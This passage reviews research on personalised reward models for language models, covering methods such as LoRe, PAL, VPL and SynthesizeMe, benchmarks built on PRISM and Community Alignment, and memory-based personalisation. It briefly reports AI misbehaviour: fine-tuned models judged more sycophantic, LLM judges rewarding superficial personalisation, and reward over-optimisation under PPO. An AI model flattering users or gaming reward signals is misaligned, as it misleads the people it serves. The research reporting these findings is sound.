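LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. This makes the weights easier to estimate from little data, but it limits which tastes the model can represent.

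Suppose two replies are equally brief and one scores a point higher on warmth. If the weight on warmth must be between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of choosing the warmer reply is between 50% and 73%. For a user who dislikes warmth and usually picks the colder reply, the best available weight is 0, which gives a prediction of 50%. A weight of −1 would lower it to 27%.

The same limit applies to any number of scores. If one response is higher on all K of them, the model must predict that every user will prefer it, because an average of positive numbers is positive. Training could avoid this by learning a separate score for coldness, but only if enough of the training users like coldness, and that score would be one of the K. The model therefore serves people with rare dislikes badly.

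Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model allows both positive and negative weights. It also retrains the whole language model to produce the shared scores, called reward features, instead of adding a table to a frozen model. To adapt to a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits the user's weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The fit can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and about 30 choices were enough for the model to work well.

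The main test used simulated users with the tastes that positive weights can't express. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, so there were 8,192 possible users. The model had to learn useful features from the users' choices alone. Given ten choices from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their preferences on other pairs.

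#### More raters or more choices from each

The researchers also analysed how to spend a fixed budget for annotation. If m raters make n choices each, the variance of the measured training loss is

(W/n + B) / m

where W is the variation in loss among one rater's choices, averaged over raters, and B is the variation in average loss between raters. Extra choices from the same people reduce only the first term. Take W = 0.2, B = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 choices. With 10 raters making 1,000 choices each, the variance is about 0.005. With 1,000 raters making 10 each, it is 0.00007.

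By this measure, one choice from each of 10,000 people is ideal, but a personalised model needs more than one choice from each person. If every rater made only one, personal weights could fit each choice separately, and the data would not show which tastes tend to occur together.

### Mixtures of prototype users

A weight on humour works badly for someone who wants a little humour but not a lot. A positive weight always favours the funnier reply and a negative one the more serious, unless one of the shared scores happens to measure moderate humour.

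PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, handles this with an ideal point, a concept that the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced. Each user has a point in the same space as the responses, and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The reward is minus the squared distance:

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖², with a_u = w_1 p_1 + … + w_K p_K

The function f is a small neural network that rearranges the space so that distance matches people's judgements. The points p_1 to p_K are prototype users, fitted to everyone's data. A user's ideal point a_u is a mixture of the prototypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

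For example, humour could be scored on a scale from 0 to 10, with prototypes at 2 and 8 and with f leaving the scale unchanged. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would then have an ideal point of 3.5, and so would prefer a reply at 3 to one at 0 or 7. But the mixture can't go beyond the prototypes, so a user who wants no jokes at all would end up at 2.

In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants jokes in a birthday message but none in a complaint. This version compares directions instead of distances. Bose and colleagues show that it is a special case of a model in which everyone shares the same set of scores but each person weights them differently.

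A new user can start from the average of the known users before making any choices. A few choices are then enough to estimate their weights, though more prototypes require more choices. On Reddit summaries, PAL predicted 59.7% of known annotators' choices with five prototypes and 59.3% with one. It trained only 594,000 parameters on top of a small, frozen text encoder. All the experiments could run on a single consumer graphics card, typically in under two hours.

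### Inferring a hidden taste

The methods with personal weights solve a small fitting problem for each new user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, which instead trains an encoder, a neural network that maps a user's choices directly to a description of that user.

The encoder takes several preference pairs labelled by one person and produces a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that represents the person's taste. It gives a best estimate and a spread for each number, because many different tastes could explain the same few choices. The reward model then scores a response using both the text and z. During training, the encoder receives some of a user's choices, and the reward model learns to predict others from the same user. A penalty keeps the distribution of z close to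 a standard bell curve, so that values between those of the training users are also meaningful.

In variational preference learning (VPL), a new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed set. One test used pairs of responses in which one was more helpful and the other more honest. Half of the simulated users always chose the more helpful response, and the rest always chose the more honest one. VPL with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model correctly predicted 76% of their choices, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model.

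The system uses the spread of z to decide what to ask. A question that everyone answers the same way gives no information about the individual, so the system looks for the set of questions whose answers should narrow z the most. In simulated robot tasks, this method needed half as many questions as random selection to perform as well. The study did not test it with language models.

They also found that reward scores could be on very different scales for different values of z. If one user's scores range over 50 points and another's over 2, a policy trained on both will mostly optimize for the first user. To put everyone on the same scale, they replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others in the data. This is again the Borda count, but computed for one person, so it no longer averages over people who disagree.

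#### Combining the encoder with shared scores

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines an encoder with the low-rank formula. Variational reward factorisation (VRF) turns each past choice into an estimate of the user's taste with its own variance, then merges these estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. For example, an estimate of 0 with a variance of 1 and an estimate of 1 with a variance of 4 merge into 0.2 with a variance of 0.8.

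Each of the K shared scores also has a position and a spread in the same space. The closer the user's estimate is to a score's position and spread, the larger the user's weight on that score. These weights are always positive and add to 1, so VRF has the same difficulty as LoRe with unusual dislikes.

VRF also makes its predictions more cautious when the scores a user cares about point in different directions:

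P(A preferred to B) = σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

Here π is the number 3.14, μ is the weighted average of the differences between A and B on the K scores, and s² is the weighted variance of those differences. For the user with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, μ is 1.4 and s² is 1.44, which lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.80 to 0.75. For a user who cared only about brevity, s² would be 0 and the formula would reduce to the ordinary one. During training, the adjustment reduces the influence of pairs on which a user's tastes conflict.

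Lee and colleagues tested VRF on simulated users, most of whom closely followed one of ten existing reward models. VRF predicted 95.1% of new users' choices, compared with 90.5% for a single reward model trained on everyone.

### A written profile

SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, describes the user in words instead of numbers. It doesn't change any model's parameters, so it also works with commercial models that developers can reach only through an online interface.

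The system first shows a language model one of the user's past prompts with the two responses, and asks it to predict which one the user chose and explain why. If the prediction is wrong, the system discards the explanation. A correct prediction can still come with a wrong explanation, so the system repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices it held back.

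A language model writes a short profile of the user from the surviving explanations and choices. An automatic search on other users' data produced the instructions for writing the profile, and the researchers found that these instructions also worked for new datasets and models. The system then repeats the guessing, again ten times, this time using the profile, to find the most informative past choices. An LLM judge compares new responses using a prompt that contains the profile and those choices.

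The checks against held-back choices are meant to prevent overfitting, but they are weak when a user has made few choices. If the system holds back three, random guessing gets all three right one time in eight, and at least one of ten independent guesses would get all three right 74% of the time. An attractive but false explanation could therefore pass the checks. The user can, however, read the profile and object to it, which is an advantage over numerical methods.

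For testing, Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five LLM judges often disagreed. Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 62.0% of Arena users' choices with the profile and examples, and 56.7% without them.

### The user's own writing

A reward model can be fitted to someone who has never compared two responses by using their own writing, such as emails. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a generative reward model that takes one to three of a person's texts as examples. The model writes out its reasoning about the texts' tone, phrasing and structure, then scores each of two new responses from 1 to 10 on how well it matches them.

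The training pairs came from the work of 63 authors, including news articles, emails and essays. The preferred text in each pair was either another text by the same author or a copy of the author's text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text was by a different author or by a language model, and some of the model's texts were imitations of the author's style.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote reasoning and scores for each pair, and the researchers discarded outputs that ranked the wrong text higher. They fine-tuned smaller models on the rest, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct ranking, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. After reinforcement learning, the trained model sometimes produced criteria that its examples had not included. For one author, its output pointed out that the whole argument of an essay grew out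 of a personal story.

The 7-billion-parameter version was right on about 94% of pairs by authors it had not seen in training, and on 92% when the texts also came from new genres, such as blogs and chat logs. These tests cover only six authors. Some of the accuracy may come from recognising machine-written text, since language models wrote many of the rejected texts but few if any of the preferred ones.

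The model also measures how closely a text resembles the user's own writing, which isn't always what the user wants. Resemblance is useful for drafting an email in the user's voice. But a person who writes in clipped fragments may want a chatbot to explain things in full sentences, and their emails don't show that preference.

### From a personal reward to a reply

The simplest way to use a personalised reward is best-of-N sampling, since the language model can write the drafts without knowing who the user is. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 drafts per prompt, and the simulated users' preference for their adapted model's choice over an ordinary reward model's choice grew as N increased. With shared scores and personal weights, the system scores each draft once and can then rank the same drafts for any number of users with a few multiplications.

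A developer can also train the policy to adapt to the user. VPL gives the policy z as an extra input and trains it on many values of z, so that one policy can later serve anyone whose z the encoder has estimated. Poddar and colleagues did this only for simulated robots, where the policy had to learn preferences such as where a user wanted a bowl placed. A DPO-based version of P-RLHF puts the user's vector in front of the prompt and trains the language model directly on each person's choices.

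Training a separate policy for every possible set of weights would be impractical. Bose and colleagues point to methods that train only K policies, one for each shared score, and combine them when writing. If π_k is the ideal policy for the k-th score under the usual drift penalty, and the user's weights add up to 1, the ideal policy for that user is

π_u(y) ∝ π_1(y)^(w_1) × … × π_K(y)^(w_K)

Suppose a policy trained for brevity writes a curt reply 90% of the time and a warm one 10% of the time, while a policy trained for warmth writes the curt reply 20% of the time and the warm one 80% of the time. The combined policy writes the curt reply 81% of the time for the user with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, and 26% of the time for the user with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The formula is exact for whole responses, but a real system writes one token at a time and can only approximate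 it. It also has to run all K models for every reply. Bose and colleagues did not test this step, and they note that it would be hard to evaluate because the people in existing datasets are not available to judge new responses.

The work of fitting the reward to a new user varies much more between designs.

| Method | What a new user supplies | Work for each new user |
|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | nothing | none, but the user gets the generic vector |
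| PAL and LoRe | a few choices | fitting K weights, in about a tenth of a second |
| Reward features | about 30 choices | one logistic regression |
| VPL and VRF | a few choices | one pass through the encoder, in under a thousandth of a second |
| SynthesizeMe | 5 to 15 choices | many calls to a language model, over 20 rounds of guessing |
| PersRM-R1 | 1 to 3 texts | none, but the model processes the texts again for every comparison |

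Lee and colleagues measured these times, which exclude the time a language model takes to process the user's past choices. By their figures, fitting a million users would take about ten minutes with VRF and roughly a day with PAL or LoRe. Fitting with any of the three methods takes little compute compared with using best-of-N sampling for every reply.

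## What personalised reward models have achieved

Personalised reward models work well on simulated users with strong, consistent tastes that conflict with those of other users. In the best-controlled tests with real people, a user's own choices added little or nothing to what a model learned from everyone's choices together. Most studies that report larger benefits compared a personalised model with one that had not been trained on such choices.

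### The people in the data

To test personalisation, researchers need several choices from the same person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries to detailed profiles of them. Participants wrote their own prompts, some about values or controversial subjects, and rated replies from up to four chatbots on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The chatbots had instructions to stay under 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings, but the limit also left them little room for a distinctive style.

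Most people supplied little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) left out everyone with fewer than six conversations, and the remaining 1,287 people averaged only about six. In the Reddit summary data, 40 annotators averaged about 3,750 pairs each, but all for one narrow task. Ryan and colleagues could write profiles for the users behind only 59% of PRISM's training pairs and 18% of Arena's, because the other users had made too few choices.

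Community Alignment has more choices per person. The study behind it, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), involved about 15,000 people in five countries, including those in a separate survey. More than 3,000 people made the comparisons. Several of them judged the same prompts, and the data include written reasons for their choices.

The study also found that the usual way of collecting preferences can miss even major differences in people's values, because chatbots' default replies are so alike. If all four replies are polite, a rating can't show who would have liked a blunt one. The researchers therefore used a new method to sample replies before asking people to choose.

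Many other studies use synthetic users. Some of these users follow a rule, such as the fixed likes and dislikes that Barreto and colleagues gave theirs. In other studies, an existing reward model makes the choices. Barreto and colleagues also tried this, with eight reward models as users on one dataset and ten on another, and their method matched or beat a reward model without personalisation in most cases. But they kept only the examples on which at least three of these users disagreed with the majority, so the test concentrated on cases where personalisation could help.

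### Why gains on synthetic users need not carry over

Unlike synthetic users, real people aren't perfectly consistent, which limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots, then asked them to rate and rank the four. Participants ranked their highest-rated chatbot first only 68.8% of the time, although they gave both judgements in the same sitting.

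The preferences given to simulated users also tend to have the form that the method assumes. If a simulated user's preference is a weighted sum of features, a model that learns weighted sums can represent it exactly. But a real person's taste may depend on the occasion or wear off with repetition.

Language models that simulate particular people are not a reliable way to test personalisation. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the transcripts of their four conversations. It identified the person's favourite chatbot 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four chatbots, the figure fell to 32.3%, and it ranked whichever chatbot appeared first in its input at the top 44.9% of the time. Averaged over everyone, its rankings still matched people's almost perfectly. Simulated users can therefore identify the chatbot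 that most people prefer while mispredicting the individual preferences that a test of personalisation depends on.

LLM judges can also overrate personalised answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had language models write personalised answers from facts about real users. Three annotators, who were not the users, judged 54.6% of these answers no better than a generic one. All five LLM judges rated the personalised answers higher than the annotators did. Several gave extra credit for openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning...", which made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. The scores from reward models trained on the annotators' ratings correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3, though the annotators agreed with one another no better than that.

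### Eight methods on three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compares eight methods on the same three datasets. P-SOUPS contains synthetic users with opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. The third dataset contains comparisons of Reddit summaries by the five most active annotators, who are the only real people in the study. The table gives pairwise accuracy with the largest training sets.

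| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| One reward model for everyone | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's code added to the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Past choices retrieved into the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group preference optimisation | 51% | 81% | 59% |
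| P-RLHF | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The gains are larger where users disagree more. P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user, improved on the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, where at least one user dissented on every pair; by 14 points on PersonalLLM, where at least one dissented on 87% of pairs; and by 4 points on the Reddit data, where at least one dissented on 49% of pairs.

The five Reddit annotators each agreed with the majority's choice on 81% to 87% of pairs. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore beat every method in the table without knowing which annotator was choosing. Most of the errors on this dataset concern things people agree on, and better general judgement would correct more of them than personalisation could.

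Personalisation also needed a lot of data to help on the Reddit summaries. With 1,000 training examples, P-RLHF scored 57% and the shared model 59%. With 10,000, P-RLHF scored 66% and the shared model 60%.

Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small network to predict someone's choices from a few examples of them. On PersonalLLM, where the users are simulated, it reached 83% accuracy with 30 choices from each new user and 85% with 100, compared with 74% for the shared model. Training a separate model on a user's full data also gave 85%, but required far more choices. Dong and colleagues report no such test with real new users, and on the Reddit annotators GPO did worse than the shared model.

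A reward model can have good average accuracy and still predict poorly for people with unusual tastes. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared model predicted this user's choices correctly 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. P-RLHF was correct 57% of the time, and a model trained only on this user's data 71%. P-RLHF had the best average accuracy of all the methods, but sharing information between users seems to have pulled its predictions for this user towards the majority's taste.

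### The cost to general quality

Training on personal preferences can damage a reward model's other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, fine-tuned it on each dataset and retested it.

| Training data | Reward model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS | one for everyone | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | one for each user | 82% | 77% |
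| PersonalLLM | one for everyone | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | one for each user | 88% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | one for everyone | 87% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | one for each user | 93% | 84% |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax" and warn of up to 20% safety misalignment. But the shared model lost more than the individual models on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, its safety score fell by 22 points, compared with 10 for the individual models. A more likely cause than personalisation is fine-tuning on data that don't cover safety or reasoning. The damage seems to be worse when the labels contradict one another, as they do for the shared model but not for the individual ones.

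The loss still matters to developers, since most personalised reward models need some fine-tuning. The individual models lost nothing on the Reddit data, where personalisation could help least. Losses were largest for the synthetic users for whom personalisation had seemed most effective.

### A benchmark with one question per user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question came with written criteria based on what that user had said they needed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Without seeing the criteria, the reward model had to pick the answer that met them.

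Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result, 75.94%, on the lifestyle questions without any information about the user. Five reward models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, four of them with personalised designs, scored between 49% and 68% without a user profile and between 52% and 71% with one made from the user's earlier posts. In every subject, the best of all the fine-tuned models was a smaller one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and given no profile.

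The benchmark doesn't test personalised reward models as their designers intended. VPL and PAL both learn from several of a person's choices, but the benchmark has only one question per user, which leaves no earlier choices to learn from. Ma and colleagues therefore adapted both methods to work from a text profile. They also trained all five models on Arena votes rather than on data resembling the test questions. The low scores show that these adapted versions failed to infer what someone wanted from their old posts, which is a different task from learning from their choices.

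The chosen and rejected answers also differ in more than personal fit. Human annotators rated the chosen answers between 4.89 and 4.99 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.72. The gap in meeting the user's criteria was much larger, about 4.9 against 1.5, but a reward model could still improve its score by recognising the generally better answer. For one question, the criteria included talking to a supervisor, which is sensible advice for almost anyone in that position. Even a classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", distinguished chosen from rejected answers with 61% to 65% accuracy.

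Gemini 3 Flash may have had another advantage because it wrote both answers in every pair. A bias toward its own prose wouldn't favour either answer, but the model might be good at detecting when one of its own answers avoids an obvious point. With the criteria in its prompt, it scored 98% to 99%, so the pairs are consistent with the criteria. But it had also written the answers from those criteria, and it's unclear whether the users would have chosen as confidently.

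Ma and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used six general reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a very small Qwen model, and then to train that model with PPO. A larger Qwen model scored the results from 0 to 1 against each user's criteria. The small model's baseline score was 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
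|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The benchmark correctly ranked InternLM2-7B first, but it ranked InternLM2-1.8B last even though that model came second in both practical tests. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, higher than for two earlier personalised benchmarks. With six models, though, random rankings would reach those values about one time in three and one time in four, respectively.

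With two of the reward models, PPO produced a policy that scored lower than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues had set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, which makes over-optimisation more likely. None of the six reward models was personalised or received a profile, so these results are about choosing a general reward model and don't show how a personalised one would affect a policy.

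### Separating shared taste from individual taste

A personalised reward model can beat an ordinary one without learning anything about individuals, because fitting it to new data also teaches it what people in general prefer. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated the two effects. They started from LoRe's low-rank formula and split each user's weights in two:

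r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

As before, e(x, y) is the frozen reward model's representation of the text and V is the table of shared scores. The new terms are w̄, the average weights for the whole population, and δ_u, user u's departure from them. Unlike LoRe's weights, these can be negative. Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same reward model, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributed.

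The frozen reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices held back for testing from 200 English-speaking Community Alignment users, who had a median of 225 pairs each. The new method predicted about 67%, and all of the gain came from the part shared across users. The per-user terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points.

The researchers looked for reasons why the personal part might not have appeared. The method normally penalises large departures from the average, but removing that penalty made no difference. Neither did restricting the test to people with at least 200 pairs, or to the 37 with at least 250.

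They then fitted the shared part to 140 users and tried to adapt it to the other 60.

| Choices from each new user | Shared part only | With personal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The frozen reward model scored 63.8% on these people, so the shared part helped with users it had not been trained on. The personal adjustment never improved on that score, and when it had only a few of a user's choices to learn from, it probably fitted noise.

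#### Checks with planted tastes

On PRISM and Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as a reward fitted to someone else. A method that can't detect individual taste would give the same result, so they also tested theirs on 60 synthetic users created with conflicting preferences. For these users, their own fitted reward predicted their choices about 40 points better than another user's did.

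They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data. They first removed any existing preference along one direction in the representations, then made half of the users favour responses that lay further in that direction and the other half favour the opposite. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a strong preference of this kind. However, the weakest preference they added was half as large as the typical difference between two responses, and a preference for slightly drier humour could be much weaker.

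#### The correction to LoRe

LoRe was about 61% accurate on the same Community Alignment data, worse than the frozen reward model. It had fitted 99.5% of its training pairs, so it had largely memorised them. On PRISM, LoRe's published accuracy was 71.0%, ten points above that of a single shared model.

Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with stray brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the preferred response just by checking for brackets. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98% with the fault and about 59% without it, the same as the unadapted reward model's.

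According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected their reported accuracies. The published 71.0% matches neither 98% nor 59%, so it's unclear what accuracy a corrected run would produce. Until someone publishes one, the figure is not good evidence that personalisation works.

#### How far the null result reaches

The experiment tested one kind of personalisation, in which each user has a different direction in the representations of a single frozen reward model. Barreto and colleagues had already found that a model trained on pooled choices may not capture the features on which people differ. Retraining the whole model might let it capture those features. A single direction also can't represent a taste that depends on the situation.

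The margin of ±0.0019 reflects variation across repeated runs of the fitting procedure, not the uncertainty from sampling only 200 people. The method also matched only about half of the synthetic users to their planted tastes, even though those tastes were strong. Scarce data is a reasonable explanation for the null result on PRISM, which has about 15 pairs per person, but a weaker one for the result on Community Alignment.

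### Tests with real users

Kirk and colleagues' experiment is the strongest positive result, because the people whose choices trained the model came back to judge it. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on PRISM twice, once with the DPO form of P-RLHF and once with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled choices. Participants talked to both versions, the original model, and a Llama model whose prompt described the participant, without knowing which was which.

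| Model | Favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the original. The pooled model, trained on other people's choices as well as the user's own, achieved about three-quarters of the personalised model's gain and scored only 1.46 points out of 100 below it. The difference between the two was statistically reliable in the ratings, but not when participants ranked the models after full conversations. Participants would have paid ten cents a week more for the personalised model, but the statistical evidence for that difference was borderline.

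The two-year gap probably isn't the main reason the benefit was so small. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences.

Fine-tuning had drawbacks in this study too. An LLM judge rated the fine-tuned models' replies about half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants tended to give higher ratings to replies with more of both traits. The researchers measured these shifts for the personalised and pooled models together, so personalisation may not have caused them.

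Smaller studies report much larger benefits. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), the system inferred the tastes of 28 volunteers from 15 choices each. The volunteers then preferred the personalised version of an answer to GPT-4o's original 67% of the time, with a margin of error from 57.4% to 76.6%. In *FSPO* (2025), 50 people preferred the personalised response to the base model's 68% of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72% of the time. Tests with simulated users on the same task had given a win rate of 82.6%. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) found that gains with simulated users carried over to people choosing between answers about food or between images.

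### What could reconcile the results

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the difference. Suppose two-thirds of people would like more detail than GPT-4o gives. A system that added detail for everyone would win 67% of comparisons without learning anything about individuals. To rule this out, the researchers could have compared each volunteer's personalised answer with one adapted to someone else, or to the whole group's choices. Kirk and colleagues made the second comparison, and most of the benefit disappeared. The model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints in *FSPO* is a stronger baseline than an unmodified chatbot, but training on varied answers doesn't teach a model which of them people prefer.

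Results also depend on which responses people choose between. The study with 28 volunteers learned its shared scores from synthetic responses that varied along chosen attributes, so a few choices could reveal a lot about someone's taste. PRISM's short replies came from chatbots behaving as usual, and may have differed too little on the qualities people disagree about. Community Alignment was designed to avoid this problem, so the explanation fits it less well.

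The methods also differ. P-RLHF trains the language model and the users' vectors together and produced small gains over a shared model on both the Reddit summaries and PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues kept the representations frozen and found no gain. Individual taste may therefore be present in these datasets but too weak, or too dependent on the topic, for a single direction per user to capture.

The evidence is most limited for tone and voice. PRISM's replies were limited to 50 words and often concerned values, the Reddit summaries were a few dozen words long, and the criteria in Ma and colleagues' benchmark mostly specify what an answer should cover. In all three, a person's liking for dry humour or long sentences had little chance to affect the choices.

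## Adapting to a person through instructions, examples and edits

A developer who can't learn much about a user's taste from a few choices can use other evidence, such as the user's requests, past writing and corrections to drafts. Most methods that use this evidence don't change the reward model. They usually add text about the user to the system prompt, which the model receives at the start of each conversation. According to Kirk and colleagues, deployed assistants typically personalise their replies this way. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT's "custom instructions" and Gemini's "personal context" as examples of places where users can supply the text themselves. Assistants can also draw on earlier conversations and data from other apps.

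### Stated tastes and preset personalities

A user can write a standing instruction once, such as "Be brief and skip the pleasantries", and the system adds it to every conversation. For a preset personality, the company writes the instruction and the user picks it from a menu. The company may also train the model for that personality, as OpenAI did with "Nerdy". A preset takes almost no effort to use, but the user can choose only from the styles on the menu, and the chosen style stays on for tasks it doesn't suit. By May 2025, Anthropic's Claude had settings for tone, voice and formality. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catch Me If You Can?* that a few such settings rarely capture a personal style.

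Both methods rely on people knowing what they want, and people can be wrong about that. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to make 750 choices about when they would want help with drafting. The effort of writing the text predicted their choices best (a correlation of 0.597), and urgency had almost no effect. Yet participants ranked urgency first when asked what mattered. A system built from their stated reasons predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 61.3% for one built from their behaviour. People may understand their taste in prose no better, though the study did not test this.

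Models can also stop following a clearly stated preference as a conversation goes on. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, a test in which a user states a preference and later asks a question that it should affect. According to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026), the test has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 everyday topics, with unrelated conversation in between. After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, models that received no reminder followed the preference less than 10% of the time. They did better when the user had stated several preferences, even conflicting ones, perhaps because repetition drew more attention to preferences in general. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and many of the preferences concerned topics such as restaurants and diets.

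Newer models can identify the right preference and still not act on it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, in which an assistant works for four simulated users. Each user has preferences on 14 matters, such as how much the assistant explains and whether it asks before acting, with separate settings for work and personal life. The assistant must name the setting it will follow before it acts on one of these matters.

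When the researchers put the correct setting and its definition in the prompt, the models named it about 99% of the time, but five settings remained hard to carry out, including terse replies, hidden reasoning and asking for information step by step. Without any information about the user, the models named these five correctly 33% of the time, and 24% of their replies got at least 4 out of 5 from an LLM judge for following the setting. With the answer in the prompt, they named 96% correctly, but only 59% of their replies reached that score. In one case, a model chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to the models' default habits of saying too much and guessing instead of asking.

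### Memory of past conversations

A memory system collects preferences without the user having to write them down. Some systems keep a file of notes and put the whole file in the prompt. Others store past messages, or facts extracted from them, and retrieve the items most similar to the current request. MemPABench tested one notes file and three retrieval systems, each with four models from 2026. Its simulated users revealed their preferences only through their reactions, over 99 sessions covering four months, and each user changed five preferences during that time.

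| What the model had | Correct setting | Correct both at work and in personal life | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Retrieval, three systems | about 50% | 20–22% | 11–15% |
| Notes file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Correct setting in the prompt | about 99% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would get 45.2% in the first column. The retrieval systems did no better than having no memory, because they rarely gave the model anything relevant. In a sample of prompts, a preference that applied to the decision appeared in 7 of 334 with retrieval and 60 of 111 with the notes file. A search for text similar to the request finds earlier tasks on the same subject, but not the user's complaints about how the assistant behaved. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant, and all the systems had stored the objection.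 One retrieval system returned the old reminder without the objection, and the other two returned only details of earlier tasks. With all three, the model again chose to contact the user often.

The notes file kept up with changes better but often applied a preference in the wrong setting. It recorded a user's preference for handling one task at a time in personal life as a general rule, and so applied it at work too. Separate memories for each project might help, and participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT for software work, tended to prefer this to one personal memory. Six of the 20 had no saved memories, because either they had turned the feature off or ChatGPT had not created any. *PairPref* (2026) lists other tests of excessive personalisation, which look for irrelevant or repeated references to the user, flattery and leaks of private information.

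Users can help by saying when their preferences change instead of leaving the system to infer it. In *HorizonBench* (2026), stating the change explicitly raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in one comparison and 11 in another.

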